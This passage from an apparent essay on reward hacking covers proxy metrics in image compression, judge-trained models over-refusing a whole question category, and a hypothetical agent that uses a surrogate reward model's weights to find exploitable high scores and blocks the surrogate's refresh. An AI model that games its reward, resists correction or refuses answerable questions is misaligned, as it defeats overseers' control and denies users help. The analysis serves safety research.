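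A fall in another measure doesn't prove that the output got worse. When Fingscheidt and colleagues tuned Cheng2020's encoder for MS-SSIM, a measure of structural similarity, PSNR was 1.9 dB lower and VMAF NEG 3.4 points lower than when they tuned it for pixel error. We can't tell from these numbers alone which version looks better. Good results are also evidence only about what the measures cover. HPSv2.1, for example, did not detect the fine noise in the earlier experiment.

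Averages can also hide the damage. Yue and Vance compared models trained by strict judges with models trained on equally strict random rejections. Both groups refused about the same number of questions they could answer, 25.5 and 26.6 per 100. Only a breakdown by type of question showed that the judge-trained models had stopped answering almost a whole category.

A useful check stops being independent once it is added to the objective. Fingscheidt and colleagues gave pixel error 80% of the weight on picture quality, and MS-SSIM and VMAF NEG 10% each. For TCM's decoder, PSNR stayed at about 35.3 dB and VMAF NEG still rose slightly, to 88.0. But PSNR is calculated from pixel error, so it could no longer serve as an independent check. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) makes the general point that when reward models and monitors are added to a training signal, the optimiser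 then optimises against the combined score, which has errors of its own.

### An agent that searches for the errors itself

In the cases so far, the engineer has chosen the optimiser, and gradient ascent finds the scorer's errors only as a side effect. Some AI safety researchers worry about an agent that looks for them deliberately. Suppose the exact model is perfect but too slow to use throughout training, so developers train an agent on a surrogate that they keep refreshing. A capable agent might get access to the surrogate's weights, use gradients to find situations with extremely high scores, and plan how to bring one about. Refreshing would come too late if the first attempt did irreversible harm. The agent might also prevent the refresh, since a corrected surrogate would give its plan a low score.

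The plan is an illustration that depends on several assumptions. The agent must have a high score from the surrogate as its goal, not just habits that earned high scores in training. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic saw reward hacking in training runs, but a model can exploit a scoring flaw without having the score as its goal. The agent also needs the weights or some other way to search, though Zhang and colleagues needed only the reward model's scores to find gibberish that it overrated.

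The high-scoring situations must be ones that the agent can bring about. Gradient ascent on a scorer's input may produce something like static, which matches no state of the world. The high-scoring situations must also be bad for people. A sufficiently robust surrogate might give its highest scores to situations close to the ones people want, in which case the agent would do little harm.

Developers could penalise situations unlike anything in the training data. Detecting that a situation is unfamiliar should be easier than scoring it correctly, but the agent could then search for errors in the detector. The penalty would also discourage good outcomes that are new. Developers could also score the agent's actions as well as their results, so that searching for the surrogate's errors gets a low score. That works only if the surrogate can detect such a search.

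The argument assumes that the exact model is perfect, so all the exploitation in it comes from the surrogate's errors, which re-scoring can measure. The engineer would have to re-score the plan before the agent carried it out, and the exact model would have to score the plan's consequences correctly from a description. If the exact model also had errors, a plan could pass that check and still be harmful.
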